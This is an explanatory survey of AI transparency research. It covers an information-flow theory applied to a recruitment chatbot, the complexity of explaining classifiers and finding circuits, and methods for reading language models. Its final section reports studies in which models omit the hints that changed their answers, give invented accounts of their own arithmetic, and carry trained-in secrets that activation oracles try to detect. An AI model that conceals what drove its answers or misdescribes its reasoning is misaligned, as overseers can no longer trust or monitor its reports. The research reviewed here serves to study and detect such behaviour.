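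Earlier theories identified a question with its possible answers. Ciardelli and colleagues object that it is unclear what counts as an answer. If someone asks who is coming for dinner, "Paul is coming", "some girls from my class" and "I don't know" are all possible responses. They think people have firmer intuitions about which information resolves an issue.

Brännström and colleagues keep this structure but replace the possibilities with information networks. The alternatives for the question "Is the CV used in scoring?" are then the set of networks in which the CV leads to the score and the set in which it does not.

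Let *S* be the set of networks that the system might be, given what the modeller knows. Let *A*₁ to *A*ₖ be the question's alternatives, *U* everything that belongs to at least one of them, and *M* everything that belongs to all of them. The paper gives three conditions:

- *S* **conforms** to the question if *S* lies within *U*.
- *S* **partly settles** the question if *S* is smaller than *U*, lies within *U*, and does not lie within *M*.
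- *S* **fully settles** the question if *S* lies within exactly one alternative.

Conformance concerns a question's presuppositions. "At which step was I eliminated?" presupposes that the asker was eliminated. If the asker got the job, their process does not conform to the question, so nothing could settle that question.

The meeting example shows flaws in the other two conditions. Brännström and colleagues claim that any state which meets the second condition rules out at least one alternative. Suppose someone wants to know whether Peter will attend and learns only that Maria will. The remaining possibilities are "both" and "only Maria". This state is smaller than *U*, which contains all four possibilities, and *M* is empty because the two alternatives have nothing in common. The state therefore meets the condition, but Peter may still come or stay away. Partial settling should instead require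 that *S* be disjoint from at least one alternative.

The third condition goes wrong when alternatives are compatible. In the proof, Brännström and colleagues assume that no network refines two alternatives at once. Yet they treat mutually incompatible alternatives as a special case of the second condition, which implies that other questions have compatible ones. Ciardelli and colleagues also allow compatible alternatives, and regard this as an advantage over older theories that required alternatives to exclude each other. Their example is "Will Peter attend the meeting, or Maria?", asked with a rising tone on each name. Its alternatives are that Peter attends, that Maria attends and that neither does. The first two are compatible because Peter and Maria could both attend.

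If someone learns that Peter will attend, their state lies within exactly one alternative, so the question counts as fully settled. If they then learn that Maria will also attend, their state lies within two alternatives, and the question no longer counts as fully settled. This contradicts the principle that stronger information supports whatever weaker information supports, which *Inquisitive bisimulation* (2018) describes as a key feature of the theory.

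The simplest fix is to replace "exactly one" with "at least one", as in the original theory. Requiring alternatives to exclude each other would also fix the proof, but it would rule out questions that matter in practice. A rejected candidate may want to know one thing she could have changed to get an interview. If either a driving licence or a better answer about teamwork would have been enough, naming one of them settles her question. Under the paper's condition, her question would remain unsettled because two alternatives are true. Yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, since their alternatives cannot both be true.

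### Three questions about a recruitment tool

The tool interviews candidates by chat. It first removes those who lack a mandatory qualification, then asks the rest questions from the template. Simple rules score the answers to fixed-response questions, and fine-tuned language models score the answers to questions that ask for free text or evidence of a competence. The tool combines the scores and gives the recruiter a ranked list. For a minority of candidates, human evaluators do the scoring instead.

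Brännström and colleagues ask whether the tool uses a CV in scoring. They find no path from a CV to a score in the tool's network, and conclude that this settles the question and that the tool does not use the CV. The developers say they left CVs out by design.

The developers' word matters more than the formal treatment suggests. The rules of refinement allow a modeller to add a new source upstream of any input, so a diagram that merely omits the CV has refinements in which a CV affects the candidate pool and, through it, the scores. The "no" therefore also requires the premise that nothing else feeds into the scoring, and inspecting the software would support that premise better than an interview.

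**Is scoring automatic?** This question stays open because the network contains both automatic paths from the answers to the score and one that goes through a human evaluator. It does not determine how any particular candidate was scored.

If the question means "Does the tool score every candidate automatically?", the network is enough to show that the answer is no. If a recruiter means "Did the tool score *this* candidate automatically?", she needs a record of the case. The provider's documentation explained how the tool selected candidates for human scoring, but the list the recruiter received did not show which candidates it had selected.

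A human evaluator takes a candidate's earlier answers into account when scoring later ones, whereas the automatic methods score each answer separately. Two candidates with the same total may therefore have been judged differently, and a recruiter who assumes a machine scored both will misread one of the totals.

To find out how free-text scoring works, a modeller extracts the part of the network between the free-text answers and their scores. It contains one channel, labelled "AI free text", with no sites in between, so the network holds no further information about how the scoring works.

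This could mean either that the modellers did not look further or that the language model has no inner structure that anyone can usefully describe. Brännström and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the test cannot distinguish them. Someone with white-box access could add a site for every number the model computes. The network would then contain a lot of structure between the answers and the scores, but this would not help the recruiter understand the scores, just as tracing every neuron in an image classifier does not reveal why it works. The test's result therefore depends on which details the modeller considers worth drawing.

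Answering some questions requires a record of a run, which the paper calls a *trace*. Any complete trace contains a candidate's answers, so anyone who can read it can answer "What did this candidate say?" The question "Would I have scored higher if I had answered differently?" is harder. In theory, someone could look it up in a list of all possible traces, which would be far too long to produce. It is more practical to put the new answer through the relevant scoring step, but someone must have the means to do this.

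### What a role can conclude

So far the test has concerned a system that the modeller can see as a whole. Most people who deal with it see only a part. Brännström and colleagues define a role by three things:

- its legitimate questions
- its structural knowledge, meaning what it knows about the system's design from manuals, training or descriptions
- its operational access, meaning the values it can read in logs, interfaces or records of actual cases

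A recruiter who has read the manual but cannot open the logs may know that some candidates go to a human evaluator, but not which ones. If she has the logs but not the manual, she might see a code beside a candidate's name and not know that it refers to human scoring.

Under this definition, a system is transparent to a role if the role's knowledge and access are enough to answer all of the role's questions. This is stricter than the paper's opening statement, which makes transparency a matter of degree. A single unanswered question would make a system non-transparent to a role that could answer twenty others, so the degree of transparency has to come from assessing each question separately.

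Hidden paths make it harder to draw conclusions even from what a role can see. For example, a recruiter may see a candidate's scores on six questions and the overall total. If something undisclosed also affects the total, the recruiter can't conclude that the six scores produced it, because the hidden factor could have added to the scores or overridden them. Brännström and colleagues therefore drop the claim that the scores led to the total, and keep only the weaker claims that the candidate's answers led to the six scores and that the answers led to the total.

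This rule is more cautious than ordinary reasoning. If the total equalled the sum of the six scores for five hundred candidates in a row, the recruiter would have good evidence that the hidden path seldom matters. The rule excludes this evidence because it covers only what a partly hidden diagram establishes. The caution still has some value, since the cases where the hidden path matters may be exactly the ones that people dispute.

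In the paper's example of an appeal, a candidate gives hostile replies to questions 3 and 4, then answers questions 5 to 20 very well. The hostile replies get zero, and all the later answers get low scores. An appeals assessor who knows that the tool scores each answer separately can see that something is wrong, because two rude replies should not have affected the other sixteen. A human evaluator who had read the rude replies might well have marked the rest down. But the assessor's records do not show whether a person or a program did the scoring, so the assessor cannot explain the anomaly.

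The scoring happens separately from the interview, but the candidate probably assumes that the chatbot judged her as they talked, because that is how it felt. She may then complain that it misunderstood the flow of the conversation, which would be the wrong complaint if flow plays no part in the automatic scoring.

### Twenty-four questions in a municipality

The municipality commissioned an assessment of the tool before adopting it. The assessors held more than ten hours of one-to-one interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the provider's representatives, and studied both organisations' policies and compliance documents. They used this material to draw networks, which they checked with the people involved.

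For senior positions, a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored the CVs on a four-grade scale and then met to choose a shortlist. An outside company gave the shortlisted candidates a personality test. After interviews and reference checks, the hiring manager made the final choice. Brännström and colleagues identified 24 legitimate questions for five roles: candidate, recruiter, hiring manager, HR manager and appeals assessor.

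They then considered three ways to fit the tool into this process. In each case, they removed the steps the tool would replace, adapted the surrounding steps and inserted the tool's network.

- In *minimal integration*, the tool takes in applications and removes candidates who lack a mandatory qualification. People assess all the others.
- In *assessment integration*, the tool's scores replace those of the recruiter and hiring manager, who still meet to choose the shortlist.
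- In *full integration*, there is no meeting. Candidates near the top of the tool's ranking go on to the personality test and interview, and the rest are out.

The table gives the verdicts for seven of the questions. An asterisk means that the role has to get the answer from someone else.

| Role and question | Before the tool | Minimal | Assessment | Full: ranked too low | Full: ranked high enough |
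|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: Was I hired, and where was I eliminated? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate: How did the criteria affect my outcome? | Yes* | Yes* | Partly* | Partly* | Partly* |
| Recruiter: Does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Hiring manager: Can I justify this candidate over the others? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not applicable | Partly |
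| HR manager: Which steps touch personal data, and can we trace it? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Appeals assessor: What was the decision based on? | Yes* | Yes* | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: Did people follow the designed procedure, according to the logs? | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Minimal integration left the verdict on all 24 questions unchanged. Assessment integration and full integration reduced what several roles could find out, although the tool was the same in all three cases. In assessment integration, recruiters bring the tool's ranking to the meeting instead of the impressions they would have formed by scoring the CVs themselves. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, while disagreeing with it means reading through a candidate's scores question by question. In full integration, no human assessor considers the candidates whom the tool ranks too low,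 so the recruiter has no basis for saying whether they met the criteria.

Someone who tested only the tool would miss all this. A statistic on whether its scores favour men would be the same for all three arrangements if the same people applied. The consequences of any bias would differ, because in one arrangement the scores decide who gets an interview and in another nobody uses them for the shortlist. The answer about CVs also changes, because the tool does not use them but the recruiter and hiring manager still score them under minimal integration.

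The tool also improved one of the answers in the table. Before the tool, the appeals assessor could not tell from the logs whether people had followed the procedure. Under assessment or full integration, the assessor could partly tell, probably because software records its steps, while the people at the meetings kept only personal notes and rough scores. Nine of the 24 questions were less than fully answerable before the tool, and Brännström and colleagues attribute eight of those entirely to the missing notes. The municipality could therefore have made much of its hiring easier to review by writing down what people said in meetings.

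The other major fault was the provider's. Neither recruiters nor candidates could see when an outsourced human evaluator had done the scoring. This was the only reason the HR manager could no longer trace personal data under assessment and full integration. Both faults were later corrected when the municipality introduced new routines for logging informal decisions and the provider was required to disclose which candidates a person had scored. A third weakness, nearly as harmful, was that staff had no good tools for searching the answers, changing an assessment or rerunning the scoring with a different answer, so they could not easily follow up a "what if" question.

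### How far to trust the verdicts

The table is less mechanical than the formal conditions make it look, because people decided which sites to draw, which questions each role should have and whether the available information was enough. Brännström and colleagues publish a verdict for each question but work through the formal steps for only a few examples. They describe the questions as illustrative and use their interviewees' professional responsibilities as a stand-in for the full range of legal duties. The percentage of questions the system can answer is therefore not a sound measure of its transparency, since adding a few easy questions would raise it.

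An earlier study shows how much depends on the modellers. In *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025) used the same kind of network to examine another company's tool, which matched candidates in a database to vacancies. Two interviewers spoke to two recruiters and a developer, and independently sketched what they heard. They found that recruiters saw the tool as a way to search, while developers saw it as a way to rank. The recruiters also did not know that when the client had supplied a job description, the tool ignored the one they had entered.

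But some of the conclusions rested on what people had told the interviewers. Gaps in employment can reveal that someone took parental leave, so they can act as a proxy for gender. The modellers ruled out this path because the interviews indicated that the tool did not use dates or lengths of employment. If the developer had been mistaken about that, the diagram would have been wrong too. Brännström and colleagues say that a structural model can only map where bias might enter, and that finding actual bias requires data.

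Another verdict in that study seems too favourable. The modellers considered whether the tool would penalise candidates whose CVs used less standard language or named less recognised employers and universities. They found no active path because the tool extracted job titles but not the names of institutions. That addresses the concern about institutions, but the tool also compared the meaning of candidates' profiles with the job requirements, so unusual wording could still have lowered a score. A different team might have modelled this path as active.

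Checking a diagram with the people it describes will catch some errors, but not those they are unaware of or prefer to hide. Brännström and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who lets his friends through the selection meeting more easily. The diagram shows a meeting that compares scores, but the friends have in effect taken another route. The researchers conjecture that any systematic departure of this kind can be drawn as an alternative path. This is plausible, and nearly true by definition if the departure can be drawn at all. However, someone must first suspect the favouritism, and would need records of past decisions to confirm it.

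Brännström and colleagues give two reasons for leaving understanding out of the theory. A clear presentation cannot supply missing information, and limiting the information to the questions that come with a role makes it more likely that the person in that role will understand it. The first reason is sound, but the second is weaker, because a recruiter may need to know how the tool scored an answer and still be unable to interpret the scores. Her question would be answerable under the theory even if she could not use the information. She may also understand the scores but have no authority to overrule the ranking, a limit that Brännström and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss human oversight.

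Mattias Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the municipal assessment. The paper discloses this and states that the firm was paid for its consultancy but not for the academic research. He still has a commercial interest in showing that the method finds problems worth fixing. The municipality and the provider both acted on the two main faults, which is some evidence that the problems were real, though a careful auditor might have found them without a formal theory. A better test would be to have a second team with no stake in the method interview the same people and draw its own network, and then to compare the two sets of verdicts.

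## How much computation an answer takes

Even when all the information needed to answer a question is available, working out the answer can take too long. If a lender published every parameter of its credit model, anyone could run the model on any application. But a refused applicant who wants to know the fewest changes that would have got her the loan may need to run it on a vast number of applications. HadCM3's calculation was too long for a person to check by hand, and some questions about models take too long even for a computer. Even at a billion applications per second, a computer would take decades to try every combination of sixty yes-or-no inputs, and about 40 trillion years for a hundred inputs.

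Trying every possibility is the crudest method, and much faster methods exist for some questions about some kinds of model. On this basis, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one kind of model more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first kind.

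### Three queries about one approval rule

Barceló and colleagues concentrate on three queries about models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no:

- *Minimum change*: how few inputs would someone have to change to flip the decision?
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: what is the smallest set of this applicant's inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are?
- *Counting completions*: if some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval?

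Suppose a lender approves an application if

3 × income + 2 × employment + guarantor ≥ 3

where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An applicant has a high enough income and a job but no guarantor, so she scores 5 and gets the loan. Without the income she would score 2, so one change is enough to flip the decision. Her income is also a sufficient reason, because it provides 3 points by itself. Her job is not, because it provides only 2.

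Now suppose the lender knows only that an applicant has a job. There are four ways to complete the application:

| Income | Guarantor | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | Refused |
| No | Yes | 3 | Approved |
| Yes | No | 5 | Approved |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | Approved |

Three of the four completions lead to approval. This does not mean the lender approves 75 per cent of real applicants with jobs, since they may be much more likely to have the income than to have a guarantor.

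For the first applicant, income is the answer to both of the first two queries, but the two queries can have different answers. If she also had a guarantor, her income would still guarantee approval, but losing it would leave her with exactly 3 points, which is still enough for approval, so flipping the decision would take two changes.

### Which questions are hard for which models

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square. For sixty yes-or-no inputs, the square is 3,600, while the number of possible combinations is 2⁶⁰, which is over 10¹⁸. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is feasible.

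A yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is "Can changing ten of this network's sixty inputs flip its decision?", because anyone can check ten proposed changes by running the network once. Finding them may be much harder, as there are over 75 billion ways to choose the ten inputs. *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would provide one for all the others. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but as Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, nobody has proved it.

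For *coNP-complete* problems, a "no" answer has an easily checked proof. For example, one counterexample proves that a set of inputs does not guarantee a decision, but for the answer to be "yes", the decision must stay the same for every combination of the other inputs. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems require searching through many candidates, each of which is hard to check. *#P-complete* problems require counting all the solutions instead of finding one.

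Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of model. Linear classifiers add up weighted inputs and apply a threshold, as the approval rule does. Multilayer networks are ordinary neural networks. Decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that branches can rejoin. No path in a diagram tests the same input twice.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
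| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Queries about networks are never easier to answer than queries about decision diagrams or linear classifiers, which fits networks' reputation. The ranking of the other two depends on the query. They tie on minimum change, linear classifiers are easier for minimum sufficient reasons, and decision diagrams are easier for counting.

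A computer can answer the first two queries quickly for a linear classifier because it can rank the inputs by how much each contributes to the decision. For the first applicant, income contributes 3, employment 2, and the missing guarantor −1. To flip the approval, the computer changes inputs in this order until the score falls below 3. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it fixes inputs one at a time in the same order until they guarantee approval whatever the rest are.

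This ranking does not help count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold. In a decision diagram, however, every application follows exactly one path, so a computer can add up the completions branch by branch. Suppose the approval rule is a tree that tests income first. Among applicants with jobs, the "yes" branch contains two approved completions and the "no" branch contains one, for a total of three.

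The difficulty with sufficient reasons arises even in plain decision trees. If the tree tests employment first, the first applicant's path is "has a job, has the income, approved". This path is a sufficient reason, but not the smallest, because the tree also approves people who have the income but no job. Finding the smallest reason requires checking the other branches, and a large tree may have far too many sets of inputs to try. So a person may be able to work through any of a tree's decisions by hand and still be unable to find the smallest reason for that decision.

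The lender's rule can be written as a linear classifier or as a decision diagram, so how much computation an answer takes depends partly on how someone has written the model down. Converting the classifier into a diagram doesn't solve the problem in general, because a polynomial-time conversion that worked for every linear classifier would make counting easy for linear classifiers too.

Barceló and colleagues do not claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. It measures only how much computation an answer takes, and an answer computed in a millisecond may still be useless. For example, if an applicant learns that the smallest change that would reverse the decision involves forty inputs, the answer is correct but hard to act on.

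### One decision or every decision

The first two queries concern one applicant, but an auditor may want to know which set of inputs determines the decision for everyone. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call such a set a global sufficient reason. For the approval rule, it contains all three inputs, because even the guarantor decides the outcome for applicants who have a job but not the income.

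The table compares the cost of finding the smallest sufficient reason for one decision and for all of them.

| Kind of model | One decision | Every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Linear classifiers | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Surprisingly, the global question is easier for decision diagrams and networks. Bassan and his co-authors explain this by showing that a single decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which nothing can be removed, whereas a model has only one such global set, made up of every input that ever matters. A computer can therefore test the inputs one at a time, which takes sixty tests for sixty inputs. Each test is still hard for a network, but programs called verifiers exist for such checks.

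It is hard to tell whether an input with a small weight ever affects a linear classifier's decision. In the approval rule, the guarantor matters only because a job is worth 2 points, exactly one short of the threshold. If a job were worth 1 point, nobody's decision would depend on a guarantor. When there are many inputs and the weights have many digits, it can be very hard to find out whether some combination of the other inputs falls just short of the threshold.

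The global answer is often less informative, however, because it includes inputs that matter only in rare cases. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines a digit classifier whose input is sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to determine every prediction on 510 held-out test images, but fifteen were necessary over all 4.3 billion possible combinations. The classifier was a decision tree, so Simas could establish the second figure by comparing its branches instead of trying every combination. For an arbitrary logical circuit, checking that even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

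Which figure matters depends on the inputs the classifier will receive. Many of the 4.3 billion combinations probably look nothing like a digit, but 510 images are too few to show that the other five blocks never matter in practice. An auditor has to decide which inputs to cover before computing the answer.

Another option is to ask for inputs that *usually* determine the decision. If all eight possible applications to the lender are equally likely, two random applicants who give the same answer about income will get the same decision about 81 per cent of the time. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that adding an input never lowers this average, but it can lower the corresponding probability for a single applicant. If the lender knows only that the first applicant has a job, her chance of approval is 75 per cent, but it falls to 50 per cent if the lender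 also knows that she has no guarantor.

This matters because a simple way to find a small set is to start with all the inputs and remove them one at a time. If probabilities can rise when inputs are removed, this method may stop too early. The method works for the global average, and Bassan and his co-authors prove that it takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, as long as the average is measured over a fixed set of data. The guarantee covers only the data in that fixed set, so it has the same weakness as Simas's eleven blocks. The corresponding problem for one decision remains NP-hard for neural networks.

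### Finding circuits inside networks

To find which parts of a network produce its behaviour, some researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that can reproduce the behaviour by itself. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding a circuit of limited size is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on all inputs.

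Here the global question is harder than the local one, the opposite of the result for sufficient reasons in networks. The results differ because of what it takes to check a candidate. A computer can check a circuit for one input by running it once, but a circuit meant to work for all inputs could fail on any of them. A sufficient reason is hard to check even for one decision, because it must hold for every combination of the remaining inputs.

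The problem remains hard for shallower networks and under the kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. They showed that finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit is easier. Such a circuit matches the network on the given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break the match, but it may also contain many unnecessary neurons.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate how much this leaves open with a tiny network. It has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1, an operation written ⊕. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. The repeated ones cancel out, so the network's output always equals x₂. Several circuits reproduce it:

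- The first five components are quasi-minimal. Removing the first one breaks the circuit, but the other four are unnecessary.
- The first three are *locally minimal*. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but someone could remove the second and third together.
- The second and fourth are *subset-minimal*, because no smaller part of this circuit works.
- The first component alone is the smallest circuit.

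The last two circuits explain the network differently. In one, the network combines x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂, and in the other it copies x₂. Both reproduce the output perfectly, so matching the output does not establish that a circuit is *the* mechanism behind the behaviour, even if the circuit is guaranteed to have no superfluous parts.

Stronger guarantees also take more computation. In a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of ten checks, while finding a locally minimal one may take on the order of a million. Each check can also take a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues used verifiers to establish that a circuit stays close to the network throughout a continuous region around chosen inputs. They report that, in the vision models they tested, even tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by checking only samples.

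### What worst-case results leave open

These are worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve *every* case of an NP-complete problem, but the lender's network may be one of the easy cases. Programs that check whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, the best-known NP-complete problem, often work well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit problems into this one. They also think the evidence so far suggests that real networks are hard to interpret, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. That could also be a fault of the methods. Artelt and colleagues call for more research on average cases, which would help settle the question.

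The results also have little bearing on small models. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have about a million combinations, so a computer can answer all three of Barceló's queries by trying every combination. Searching for circuits becomes unmanageable sooner, because even a network with two inputs can have a great many subsets of components. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a search for circuits in very small networks trained to imitate logic gates. There were so many possible circuits that the search covered only those that left out more than 30 per cent of the components.

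Approximate answers are often good enough, but some are harder to compute than others. Someone can estimate what share of completions a network approves by running it on 10,000 random ones, and the estimate will usually be within one percentage point. Sampling fails for very rare outcomes, because if the network approves one completion in a billion, the sample will almost certainly contain no approvals. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can approximate even a tiny count to within a small percentage of its true value in polynomial time for linear classifiers but, under standard assumptions, not for networks.

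Removing inputs one at a time gives a quick approximation to the smallest sufficient reason for a tree or a linear classifier, but the result depends on the order. Take an applicant with the income, a job and a guarantor. If the computer removes income first, the job and guarantor together still provide 3 points, which is enough. It cannot then remove either of those, so it stops with two inputs, although income alone would have been enough.

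Finding the smallest input change that produces a requested output looks harder still. Artelt and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one for networks with a single hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs. However, they score each proposed change by both its size and how far the model's output remains from the requested one. Because size can add only a limited amount to the score, a gap this large most likely arises when the algorithm's proposed change doesn't produce the requested output.

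A lender is rarely in that position, because it has records of people the model approved. A computer can quickly find the approved applicant most similar to a refused one. The lender could then truthfully tell the refused applicant that having the same inputs as that person would have changed the model's decision. It could not say whether a smaller change would also have worked, and some of the changes may be impossible for her.

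Artelt and colleagues suggest that some kinds of model may be unsuitable where people need exact answers. A lender who wants to promise applicants the smallest change could use a linear classifier with whole-number weights. With sixty yes-or-no inputs and weights from 0 to 100, there are at most 6,001 possible totals. A computer can count completions by going through the inputs and recording how many ways there are to reach each total, which takes about 360,000 steps instead of 10¹⁸.

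## Asking language models about their own workings

Questions about a lender's small linear classifier are easy to answer, but nobody knows how to build a classifier like that to write essays or computer code. People use language models for those tasks. These are neural networks with billions of parameters that take in text and repeatedly predict the next *token* (a word or part of one). Most questions about networks this large can't be answered exactly. But anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a reply in fluent sentences, which isn't possible with a credit model.

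Suppose someone gives a language model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and it continues with "8". They could ask the model how it reached that answer. Researchers with access to its internals could also train a second model to describe what is happening inside the first, or change something inside the first and see whether its answer changes.

### The model's own account

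Asking a model to explain its own workings requires only black-box access, which means being able to send it questions and read the text it returns. The model may give its account before the answer, as in *chain-of-thought* reasoning, where it writes out intermediate steps, or afterwards, when a user asks for an explanation.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But when the researchers traced the computation, they found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that it ends in 5.

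The model's explanation was a good description of how people add. Language models learn to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but they learn to do sums because training favours parameters that give the right number. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the calculation. A model can also rewrite its explanation for a child or an engineer, which may make it clearer but is no evidence that it is true.

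Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to be faithful, because the model takes its own earlier text as input when it predicts the next token, so the written steps can affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers tested this on Claude models by cutting the written reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If a model gives the same answer however much of its reasoning they cut, the answer probably did not depend on that reasoning.

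Another kind of test checks whether a model reports using a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. When a hint changed Claude's answer, its written reasoning usually gave other grounds for the new answer.

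These rates depend on the set-up. *Lie to Me* cites a study that found three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1) substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. That study used only one collection of exam questions and one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. The rates also depend on what researchers count as mentioning a hint. If a model writes "the professor says C, but I will work it out myself" and then picks C after some unconvincing algebra, it has mentioned the hint while denying that it mattered.

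A hint test also covers only the factor that the researchers planted, so a model could mention every hint and still misreport everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. Each argument may read well, but something other than the rivers' lengths probably produced at least one of the answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful overall, but not entirely so.

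People who supervise a model often don't need its written reasoning to be complete, as long as it includes the factors they are looking for. *Lie to Me* reports that some researchers call this property *monitorability* and distinguish it from faithfulness, because a model can seem faithful and still leave out key factors. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6.

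### A second model that reads the first

At each token and in each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers called an *activation*. People can't read these lists by eye, but they can train a second model to answer questions about them. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed this in 2024 under the name LatentQA. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, each training example consists of an activation, a question about it and the right answer. To make one, researchers might tell the first model to talk like a pirate, record its activations, and pair them with a question about how the assistant speaks. Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that it is uncertain how well what the second model learns generalizes to new cases.

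Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a wider range of tasks. Their oracle is a further-trained copy of the model it reads. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add an activation from the first model:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and v is the first model's activation, rescaled to the same length as h. The oracle then answers in words. Its training set of about a million examples included questions about the first model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks that involved predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations.

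The researchers checked the oracle's answers using models with known secrets. In one test, 20 versions of a Google model had each learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, where the secret was an encoded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracle did better in both tests even though nobody had trained it on models with secrets. But it was still wrong about the secret word nearly four times out of five, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

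An oracle may also answer correctly without detecting anything the first model inferred. Suppose the first model has just read "My flight leaves at six and I still can't find my passport". The oracle could reconstruct those words from the activations and infer from them that the speaker is worried, as any reader could. Researchers call this *text inversion*. Because the oracle is itself a capable language model, it may even guess the answer from the question alone.

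*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced a test of whether a reader can get information from a model's activations that is not in the text. Researchers train a model on facts about invented people, show it only a person's name, and ask the reader for a fact such as that person's favourite food. The LatentQA readers in the study did not score significantly above chance. In Karvonen and colleagues' own version of the test, their readers scored about 14 per cent with three models whose parameters are public, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained reader. They scored 35 per cent with Claude Haiku 3.5. These readers evidently got some information beyond the text, though not reliably.

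Activation oracles did worse outside tests in which the researchers already knew the model's secret. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that their answers were often too vague to be false, and confidently wrong when the researchers pressed for detail. Many apparent successes turned out to be text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the input text from the activations and answers from that text.

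Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix this with better training questions. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part alone. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark, where guessing gets 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They describe the gains in capability as marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

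Bauer and colleagues also found that some poor results came from the scoring. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right only half the time, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But given one sycophantic case and one ordinary one, it leaned further towards "yes" on the sycophantic one 83 per cent of the time. Another test asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 when given activations from the last 50 tokens, a higher score than the model itself got when asked the same question with the full text.

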